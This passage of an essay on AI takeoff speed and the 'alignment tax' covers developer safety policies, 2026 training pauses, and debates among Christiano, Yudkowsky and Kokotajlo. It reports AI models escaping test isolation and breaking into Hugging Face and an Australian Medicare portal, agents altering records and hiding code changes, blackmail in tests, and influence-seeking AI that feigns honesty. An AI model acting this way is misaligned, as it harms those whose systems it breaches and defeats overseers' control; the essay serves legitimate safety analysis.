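The table includes no promise to delay when several developers are close together and one of them is careless. People have feared this situation since the original argument about racing, and it is when a developer is most tempted to skip safety. Anthropic can still pause in such a case and writes that it would strongly consider doing so, but rivals and the public cannot count on it.

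Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer that paused alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. The two-developer example does not support this by itself, because a developer that bears the alignment tax alone still reduces the chance of disaster from 12% to 6%. Anthropic must also assume that a company that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research or influence others. That is plausible for a long pause but much less plausible for a short one, and the same argument could be used to excuse almost any cut in safety. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

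People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticized the company for abandoning many commitments, including a promise not to proceed if that would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence from inside the company, pointed out that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic had presented the policy as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change.

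In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance, thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Under a conditional policy, companies could then keep relaxing their safeguards in response to one another.

OpenAI's policy has had a similar clause. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area before deploying it, and to have safeguards for a model with "Critical" capability even during development. But OpenAI reserved the right to adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that it did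 not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than that developer. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom, though each company could still weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of its least careful rival.

The wording of these policies matters more as governments come to rely on them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, note that new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account. If a law only requires a company to publish and follow its framework, a clause that depends on what rivals do still applies.

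### Three delays

In 2026 both companies also slowed some of their work, which is better evidence of how much alignment tax they will accept than anything in a policy.

OpenAI's first pause followed two events. During an internal test of their hacking ability, its models escaped the systems meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

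On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned such training run was still on hold. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and from each other, and to extend its monitoring. It wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

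Some of the cost continues after the pause. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, close to what Anthropic's first classifiers added. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, and that Anthropic did not think it needed to slow down too. So for a while OpenAI was paying a tax that its main competitor was not.

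In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains these models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

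Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new generation of models by six weeks. Citing TechCrunch, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that no safety incident had caused this delay, whereas OpenAI's September pause followed several (*Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”*, 2026). In one, an AI agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images.

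Christiano's rate for falling AI costs, a halving every six to twelve months, gives a rough estimate of how far these delays set developers back. If a developer stopped all progress while its rivals continued, two weeks would leave it 3% to 5% behind, eleven days 2% to 4%, and six weeks 8% to 15%. The companies probably lost less during the delays, because their other research continued. OpenAI's total loss is harder to estimate because its largest run stayed on hold after the first pause ended.

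The August pause is good evidence that a written commitment can affect a company's behaviour. OpenAI had said in advance what it would do if a model reached the critical level, and it slowed down when it thought Astra might have. But it had strong reasons to slow down even without the commitment. Its models had just broken into another company's computers, and a second break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. We therefore can't tell from the pause whether OpenAI would slow down as much to reduce a risk that had not yet embarrassed it.

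OpenAI says the September pause had a real competitive cost, but it has not published a figure. It was also short of computing power that month. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If pausing training freed computers to serve customers, the added revenue would have offset some of the lost progress. On the other hand, OpenAI had already borne the cost of one pause in August when it chose to pause again about a month later.

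Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence that a developer is willing to accept the alignment tax without an accident forcing it to. The delay was longer than OpenAI's two pauses combined. But Anthropic disclosed it while asking governments to slow the whole industry, when it had an obvious interest in looking careful. Delaying one stage of training also may not set a developer back much if researchers can use the time to improve the later stages.

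None of the delays tested whether a developer would keep delaying for months while a careless rival caught up. They do suggest that some voluntary delay is possible despite competition. Most of the work OpenAI described went into security and containment, which protect a company from hackers and lawsuits as well as from misaligned AI. It may be harder to persuade a company to take precautions that almost entirely benefit other people.

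### Agreeing to slow down

The companies have started to ask for the agreement that the two-developer example calls for. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, although a consensus might be hard to reach.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for legislation to slow the development of the most capable AI. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers would raise as they became more confident in their safety methods. They argued that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from being disadvantaged. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want developers to have safeguards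 in place before each increase.

A limit needs a measure that every company accepts. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of what models gain by reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI's figures also come from its private code, so outsiders cannot check them. A company could cheat by staying within a perplexity limit while improving its models in other ways.

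Companies that agree to slow down may also break the law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

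The two-developer example shows why antitrust law is a difficulty. An agreement to pay the tax raises each developer's expected profit from 88 to 90 and may make customers wait longer for a better product. A cartel also raises its members' profits by preventing competition. Unlike a cartel, the safety agreement removes a 12% chance of disaster, but a court would have to decide whether the companies needed to restrict competition to achieve that.

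A broad antitrust exemption could let companies disguise an ordinary cartel as a safety agreement. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most of those who answered opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share safety research or warn each other about accidents, but it would protect them much less if they agreed on how long to stop training.

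### Laws, liability and customers

A law can make every developer pay the tax without a deal between competitors. In the two-developer example, a fine of just over 4 is enough if inspectors catch every developer that skips the safety work. If they catch only one in five, the fine has to be more than 20. The fine therefore has to be larger when skipped work is harder to detect, and inspectors can detect a missing filter much more easily than a model with hidden aims.

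The details of a law can affect how much of this incentive remains. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the organizations that evaluate models would not need a licence. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, in The Next Web, reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

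The burden of proof matters most for the risks that are hardest to detect. If a developer skips an expensive alignment test, the government may have no evidence of danger to show a court. If the developer had to show that its model was safe, skipping the test would weaken its case. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, which could lower the alignment tax in states with stricter rules. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. A company can sincerely want its rivals to bear the alignment tax and still prefer a law that adds little to its own burden.

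Existing laws leave many safety practices up to the companies. In May, OpenAI published a framework explaining how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI noted in the announcement (OpenAI, 2026) that its separate Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Because the law doesn't require those practices, they are the easiest to drop under competitive pressure.

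Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause. In the two-developer example, each careless developer has only a 6% chance of causing a disaster, so damages would have to exceed about 67 to make skipping alignment work unprofitable. But a developer that causes a disaster loses everything and cannot pay, so the threat works only if it has bought insurance or set the money aside beforehand. Liability is much better suited to accidents that a company survives, such as a break-in at another firm. If gradual progress brings many small accidents before any large one, courts and insurers will have more chances to make carelessness expensive.

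Customers can also cover part of the tax. If they pay 5 more for a safe system, a tax of 10 becomes a net cost of 5, and both developers pay it. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files has good reason to want one that stays within its instructions. But the complaints about Anthropic's safeguards suggest that customers are less willing to pay to protect strangers. Customers also can't reward a developer for making a safer system if they can't tell that it is safer.

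Another problem with laws is that they apply only within national borders. Jensen and colleagues note that governments may regulate too little because each wants its own developers to win, which is the two-developer problem with countries as the players. They describe a possible bargain, which Stafford and Trager modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leader shares some of its technology and the others leave the race. The leader gains from this only if its rivals are not too close. So although gradual progress makes coming second less harmful, it also makes this kind of treaty harder to arrange.

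A gradual takeoff may make other agreements easier to keep. If the developers in the two-developer example choose again with each new generation of models, one that breaks an agreement gains 4 the first time. Once its rival finds out and stops paying the tax too, each loses 2 per generation compared with keeping the agreement, so two such generations cancel the gain from cheating. The agreement can hold without a court or a world government as long as developers can detect cheating quickly and none expects the next generation to settle the race.

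## What should safety strategy be if no single moment decides the outcome?

If no single generation of models settles the race, a careful developer can't make the world safe just by building and aligning the first powerful system. Other developers will soon have systems nearly as powerful, and someone will have to keep all of them safe for years. People could also lose control gradually, without any one event that a safety team could have prevented.

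### Losing control a little at a time

Christiano described two ways this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first begins with developers training AI by trial and error, which works best for goals that are easy to measure. This makes it easier to train an AI to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true.

Suppose a city rewards an automated police system for reducing complaints. At first, complaints fall because the system solves more crimes. Later, it reduces them further by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. The city can add new measures and ban particular tricks, but as the system becomes more complicated, officials need other AI systems to check it, and they have to train those on something measurable too. Christiano expected similar problems in companies and legislatures. Most people would be getting richer, so they could honestly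 disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would also fall behind the others.

The other danger is that some AI systems will seek influence for its own sake, so even a gradual takeoff can end in a sudden loss of control. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and scoring well helps a system that seeks influence. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Such systems might behave well until so much depended on them that people could not recover if many failed at once. Christiano thought this kind of mass failure would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

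In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Christiano imagined a world with ten bad AI employees for every person. People might be unable to replace them because nothing else did the work as efficiently, or because the AIs had taken over the means of replacing them. He compared humanity to a rich person whose instructions never quite lead to anything, and who can't find out who is responsible. He guessed that only one to five years would pass between AI doubling people's productivity and AI making their labour obsolete.

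Both of Christiano's stories involve misaligned AI, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if each AI system did what its user asked. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers with wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI replaces all these people, citizens may keep the right to vote while their government loses most of its practical reasons to listen to them. They compare this with states that depend less on their citizens because they live on oil revenue.

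People could become richer while this happened. Labour has received about 60% of US output for more than a century. If the economy grew twentyfold while that share fell to 6%, workers would earn twice as much in total but have much less say in what the economy produced. In a more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

A remedy for one part of the problem can make another part worse. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. If they are right, even an alignment tax of zero would not be enough to keep people in control.

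Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of this kind include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that could reduce it. People who expect to lose their jobs or political power may organize, and so may their opponents. This could lead to a reversal, a serious conflict, or different paths in different countries. Jedlička also thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before the AI exists.

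This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to weaken it. Much depends on when people resist, because a strike loses nearly all its power once companies no longer need workers. People may not be alarmed enough to strike until they have lost most of their bargaining power.

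### Why one narrow system used to seem enough

Yudkowsky's preferred way to avoid years of competition is a pivotal act, in which the first capable project uses its AI for a single action that ends the danger from all later projects. In 2022, he gave the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He used the example to indicate roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, and did not recommend the act itself. He reasoned that five other actors would be able to destroy the world within two years of the leader gaining that ability, and that building a weak, safe system would do nothing to stop them.

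A strategy that relies on one decisive act can tolerate a very large alignment tax, because it incurs the tax only once. Suppose a project is a year ahead of its rivals, and an unaligned AI could complete the act in a week. An aligned AI that works at one twentieth of the speed, a tax of 95%, would need 20 weeks and still finish with 32 to spare. But a company that sold such a slow system would soon lose its customers.

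The pivotal act in this example depends on the large lead that Christiano thought unlikely. A project only six weeks ahead would run out of time, and rivals with AI nearly as good might be able to defend their computers against it.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (August 2019), Christiano said he cared more about competitiveness than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did. People at the institute talked about an AI that could copy a strawberry without causing serious damage. Christiano agreed that a good alignment method should make this possible, but thought the example made it easy to overlook whether the aligned AI was as good at its work as other AIs.

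Christiano criticized pivotal acts more directly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argued that a laboratory strong enough to stop everyone else from building AI could also impose whatever government it liked, so existing states would see it as a threat to their survival. He thought ordinary political influence was more likely to work. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* adds that a laboratory planning a pivotal act would frighten its rivals into racing harder to carry out their own.

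Christiano also denied that any one act had to be decisive. Aligned AI could help with alignment research, convincingly demonstrate the danger of unaligned AI, and use resources that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow. Yudkowsky thought measures like these would be too weak to stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later. The measures could be enough if each makes disaster a little less likely and the careless company faces many capable defenders, but they would help little against a company that suddenly leapt ahead of everyone.

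### Working ahead of the companies

Without a pivotal act, aligned systems have to compete for years, so Christiano worked on the kinds of AI that companies were already building instead of a separate, safer design. This makes sense if today's methods develop fairly continuously into the ones that will produce AGI.

In the AI Impacts interview, Christiano accepted that his work might be useless if developers switched to a very different kind of AI. But he thought other kinds would pose many of the same smaller problems, and that powerful AI would probably involve learning, whatever other methods it used. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve alignment on paper in advance, with no further engineering needed, and thought people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put that chance close to zero.

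Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the speed of takeoff changes which research is worth doing. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious, so the few people already worried about it have to do most of the work. In a slow takeoff, alignment problems appear in ordinary products and companies hire large numbers of people to fix them, so people who start early should look for the problems that companies will neglect.

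Shlegeris had come to think that companies would use simple versions of several well-known alignment proposals without encouragement. He reasoned that a company already using AI to answer questions would naturally use AI to help check its next model's answers. He called Christiano's iterated amplification "futurism, not a proposal". His prediction about companies has held up well. Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations for misuse, and OpenAI uses about a fifth as much computing power for monitoring as for the work it monitors.

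Shlegeris expected people to notice slight misalignment in products they used every day, and thought small catastrophes would make the larger danger more obvious. One reader replied that companies would fix the problems customers could see and leave the rest. Facebook, for example, had a reason to change a news feed that annoyed its users, but less reason to change one that misled them in ways they enjoyed. Worse, rewarding an AI for answers that look good may train it to hide its mistakes. Shlegeris's argument is strongest for failures that annoy paying customers, so early researchers have a good reason to concentrate on failures that nobody would notice.

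Another reader pointed out that some research takes a certain amount of time no matter how many people work on it. If takeoff lasts five years and the necessary research takes six, a thousand new researchers in the fifth year may not help. A field can also take decades to accept a correct idea, as geology did with plate tectonics. So even someone certain of a slow takeoff has reason to start the slowest work now.

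### Learning from weaker systems

A gradual takeoff gives people a chance to make mistakes with AI that isn't yet strong enough to do irreversible harm. OpenAI based its strategy partly on this idea. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, the company assumed it would be safest to reach AGI soon, through a slow and continuous takeoff.

Learning from weak systems works only if they fail in some of the same ways as strong ones, and if people notice and fix the cause in time. Yudkowsky doubted the first condition. He accepted that people could learn a good deal from weak systems, but thought many problems would appear only when AI was already dangerous. If half of all alignment problems first appear after AI starts deceiving its developers, the systems that have those problems might already be hiding them. He also stressed that developers must succeed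 on the first "critical" try, because a failure at that point would kill everyone.

Christiano agreed about the critical try but thought people could learn a lot from experiments before it. Researchers can deliberately create deceptive behaviour in a weak model and study it. If they learn to prevent deception, they can study the other problems it hides, which hardly matter otherwise because deception alone would be fatal. He also thought it would be hard for an AI to hide its full abilities throughout training, because training selects for impressive work.

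Paul Christiano worried that developers might not use what they learned. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it before it was too late. He thought this made the institutional problem "vastly harder" but had much less effect on the scientific one.

Researchers have had some success in learning from failures they provoked on purpose. Anthropic describes tests in which leading models took harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. The company has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, which suggests that developers can often fix a failure once they can reproduce it. But in further case studies, agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript, so success on the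 blackmail tests did not eliminate all related misbehaviour.

### Two failures in 2026

Accidents outside the laboratory are a harder test, because someone has to notice them first. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal by finding a way to make the server run instructions without a password. The agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

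OpenAI did not discover the breach until mid-August, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). At the time, OpenAI was reviewing past training and tests because of the separate break-in at Hugging Face in July. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public government inbox. Officials read it the next day, waited until 15 September to tell Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays within the government.

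Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026) and ordered a forensic investigation. OpenAI agreed it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI found the first breach, in June, only because a more conspicuous one in July made it look back. Without the July breach, the company might have kept using the same precautions without knowing that they had failed.

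An 84-day delay matters more when AI is improving faster. At Christiano's rate of falling costs, a developer could buy 17% to 38% more capability for the same money by the time the government heard about the breach. If capability doubled every month, it would grow almost sevenfold in those 84 days, and the lessons of the breach might already be out of date.

Anthropic made a more specific correction after its failure the same summer. In July it disclosed that several models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task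 and alerts a person.

These cases and OpenAI's pauses in August and September support the view that companies respond to visible failures. But most of the corrections make it harder for a model to reach outside systems without necessarily making it less inclined to try. Containment is still worth having because it gives researchers more time to work on the model's motives, though it could also make the remaining problem less visible. Christiano warned in 2019 that if people were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that persuaded them to make expensive changes.

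### Using today's AI to align the next

Christiano did not expect people to align every future generation of AI themselves. In the 2019 interview, he compared the task to breeding an animal slightly more intelligent than a human but still friendly and docile, which could then help breed a slightly more intelligent one. He wanted to leave the next generation, which would mostly be AIs, in a position about as good as ours.

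This plan works only if AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee that order.

Christiano thought AI would probably gain abilities in a favourable order. An AI can suggest ideas, find flaws in them and propose changes well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can do that, he expected it to also speed up alignment research greatly. He also thought that checking good work is much easier than producing it in almost every field, so people could use an AI's ideas without trusting it completely. Yudkowsky doubted that people could check the kind of work that would matter most.

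Speeding up all research equally would not be enough. Suppose that, at the present pace, researchers need four years to solve alignment and developers need three to build a dangerous AI. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment takes two years and the dangerous AI takes 18 months, so alignment still comes too late. To finish first, alignment research would have to speed up about 2.7 times while other AI research only doubled its pace. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is therefore little help in judging whether alignment is catching up. A developer that wants this plan to work has to give alignment researchers a larger share of its staff, computing power and access to its best models.

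### Making rules while people still have leverage

Faster research also leaves governments less time. In the last example, the dangerous AI arrives 18 months earlier, but a parliament may not pass laws any faster.

People who expect a gradual takeoff often hope that the danger will become obvious while governments can still respond. Christiano said in 2019 that most people don't want to build an AI that destroys what they value, so clear evidence would make them more careful. He gave even odds that humanity would rise to the challenge. By 2022, the COVID-19 pandemic had lowered his confidence. He thought people might not agree about the danger until AI already posed a serious risk each year, and that even if they agreed, their response might be useless.

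Writing detailed rules too early is also risky. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that a slow takeoff could change society so much that today's institutions and policies no longer fit when superhuman AI arrives. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, however, suggests that governments may make better decisions if they have had time to adopt weaker AI. The spread of weaker AI could also make misinformation and biological weapons more dangerous, though the paper argues that the benefits outweigh the harms.

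Governments can start by measuring whether human influence over the economy is passing to AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI. A government could decide in advance what it will do if these figures pass certain levels. Officials could then act without first having to agree on whether society had "gone off the rails", and they would have chosen their response while they still depended on voters and workers. This would not solve the problem of competition between countries.

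### Helping more than one developer

If the first project to build AGI wins everything, safety researchers should concentrate on the project most likely to be first. But if many developers remain close in capability, researchers may do more good by working on methods that all the developers will use.

If ten developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others, the total risk is about 18%. Making one developer perfectly safe reduces it only to 17%, while halving the risk at all ten reduces it to about 10%. A cheap method that every developer adopts can therefore reduce the total risk more than an excellent method that only one will pay for.

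The calculation changes if one developer is far ahead or much more dangerous than the others, or if the developers' failures are not independent. If all ten adopt the same method and it has a hidden flaw, their systems could fail together. Christiano imagined a gradual takeoff ending suddenly in this way. It would be safer for developers to share what they learn about failures while using several different ways to catch them.

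### When a gradual takeoff is harder

A gradual takeoff can also make alignment more demanding. A commenter on *Takeoff speeds* pointed out in 2018 that in a fast takeoff, an aligned AI only has to be capable enough to prevent unaligned AI from being created, and its strongest opponents are humans. In a slow takeoff, it may have to compete with unaligned superintelligences that other people have already deployed, while remaining safe itself. An aligned system with half the ability of an unaligned one might be able to prevent unaligned AI from being created but not to compete with it. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption also holds only if aligned systems can keep up.

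Christiano agreed that neither slow nor fast takeoff was strictly easier, since some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast. He thought the real world would be messier than either case, so he preferred one plan that worked in several simple situations to a collection of plans that each worked in one.

The choice depends on how likely a gradual takeoff is. Suppose people can choose one of three plans, with these invented chances of success:

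| Plan | If takeoff is gradual | If it is sudden | Overall, if gradual is 67% likely | Overall, if gradual is 40% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep aligned AI competitive and learn from failures | 60% | 5% | 42% | 27% |
| Prepare one narrow system for a pivotal act | 10% | 40% | 20% | 28% |
| Develop methods that help in either case | 35% | 30% | 33% | 32% |

The first plan is clearly best at the odds Christiano used to give, about two to one in favour of a slow takeoff. But a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* reported that Christiano had recently put the chance of a slow takeoff at 40%. At those odds, the best plan is the one that helps whether takeoff is slow or fast.

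The 40% refers to Christiano's own test. Smooth growth can fail that test if it is fast enough, so he may still think a sudden jump is unlikely. But a very short takeoff would leave little time to learn from failures, so methods that work whether takeoff is slow or fast are more attractive. One example would be a reliable way to tell whether an AI is deceiving its developers. Companies could use it on every model they sell, and a project with only one chance to get things right could use it before going ahead.

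## When could a delay become decisive again?

A careful developer can delay and stay competitive only while a few months of work make a modest difference to capability. If capability doubles once a year, a six-month delay leaves the developer 29% behind. If AI then makes research ten times as fast, capability doubles about every five weeks, and the same delay leaves it 97% behind. This can happen without a large jump at any step, so the developer could watch every intermediate system appear and still end up like the careful project in the original argument, which lost everything because it finished a month late.

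A three-month lead during a tenfold speed-up equals 30 months of progress at the former pace. That is most of the three years it took to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3, according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). During such a speed-up, Anthropic's six-week delay this year would have set it back by 15 months of progress at the former pace.

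### Thirty years ahead

Kokotajlo made an early version of this argument in 2019. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's view that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

He compared countries with the world of 30 years earlier. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had an advantage of about 400 Elo points, or roughly a 90% chance of winning, in a war against the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, a great power with a 30-year lead could have conquered everyone else. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks to between three years and four months, and technology companies often have leads that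 long.

No country gained such a lead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain passed laws to keep its inventions at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would find secrecy easier, because it has fewer places to leak from than a whole economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

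Some readers doubted the history. One argued that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough. The same reader noted that the United States had roughly a 30-year advantage in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan and still failed politically. Another pointed out that the 30-year figure comes from countries that were already a large part of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about one hundred-thousandth of world output, so it would have to double about 17 times to match everyone else.

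Christiano objected that a company hoarding its discoveries would fall behind companies that trade, because it would give up the income it needs to buy chips and other companies' technology. A reader answered that a company can sell the use of an AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax a booming economy to pay for a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He remained sceptical that a company could do it.

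### Does a lead grow or shrink?

Kokotajlo himself found the most serious flaw in his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He imagined two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks a great deal. The wind represents discoveries that everyone can use.

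The same thing can happen to a developer that is three months ahead when research becomes ten times as fast:

| Source of the speed-up | Lead in progress at the old pace | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own AI | 30 months | 3 months |
| 90% shared, 10% each developer's own AI | 3.3 months | 10 days |
| Entirely shared | 3 months | 9 days |

In the top row, the leader's AI starts to speed up its research three months before the rival's AI can do the same. The leader makes 30 months of progress in those three months. In the bottom row, everyone gets the same new method or cheaper chips on the same day. The leader keeps its existing lead, but the rival can now make that much progress in nine days.

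Multiplying the lead by ten is therefore correct only if the leader keeps the source of its speed to itself. If the leader shares it, as in the bottom row, neither developer can easily dominate the other, but the leader can still spend only nine days on extra safety work before it falls behind. Each additional month of that work puts it behind by another ten months of progress at the old pace.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a lead would be much harder than he had thought, though he did not rule it out. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage.

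Anthropic today is somewhere between the top and bottom rows. METR found that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, mostly because of AI, which suggests that a developer's own systems can provide much of the speed-up. But Anthropic also sells access to many of its models, and customers can use them for their own research. The company would move closer to the top row if it kept its best research models for internal use.

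### From a fifth of the work to all of it

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, published a detailed model of how fast a continuous takeoff might be. It starts with the money developers spend on training, the computing power each dollar buys, and the quality of their algorithms. Together these determine "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for improvements in software. Davidson assumed that AI becomes continuously more capable as effective compute rises.

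Davidson measured takeoff from the first AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive work in the economy, weighted by value, to the first that could do all of it. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. According to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, he considered anything from ten to a billion times possible.

Two feedback loops speed up AI progress. Impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs. AI also does a growing share of the research on software and chips. Davidson estimated that automating 20% of the cognitive work in AI research would make that research about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% would make it 1.8 times as fast.

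If effective compute grows fivefold each year, it takes almost six years to grow 10,000-fold. At tenfold a year it takes four years, and at a hundredfold it takes two. Davidson expected growth of more than fivefold a year and thought a hundredfold possible. He gave the takeoff a 50% chance of lasting less than three years, a 25% chance of lasting less than one, and a 20% chance of lasting more than ten. He expected superintelligence within another year unless people chose to go slower.

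Alexander compared this kind of progress to the side of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but is still far too steep to ski down. In three years, a company might fit in several six-month safety reviews, but governments would have little time to agree on a treaty.

These figures depend heavily on guesses. If developers need much less computing power to build AGI than Davidson assumed, his estimate of the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year rises from 25% to about 40%. He also guessed that investors would not fully recognize AI's importance until around 2034, a date Alexander, writing in 2023, already considered far too late. The model therefore gives some reason to expect a faster takeoff if AGI arrives earlier than Davidson thought.

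The main uncertainty is how much AIs doing research could achieve without more chips. In one of Davidson's examples, a developer that has just trained an AGI could run 100 million copies of it, which would double the quality of AI software in about a month. But the copies would take longer if they had to wait for experiments.

Economists describe such bottlenecks with a number called ρ. If research depends equally on labour *L* and experiments *C*, its speed is (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ). Davidson used a ρ of −0.5, based on similar cases in economics. If the number of experiments stays fixed, ten times as much labour then makes research 2.3 times as fast, a hundred times as much makes it 3.3 times as fast, and even unlimited labour makes it at most four times as fast. Until the developer got more chips, a three-month lead would therefore equal at most a year of progress at the earlier speed.

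### When software alone could do it

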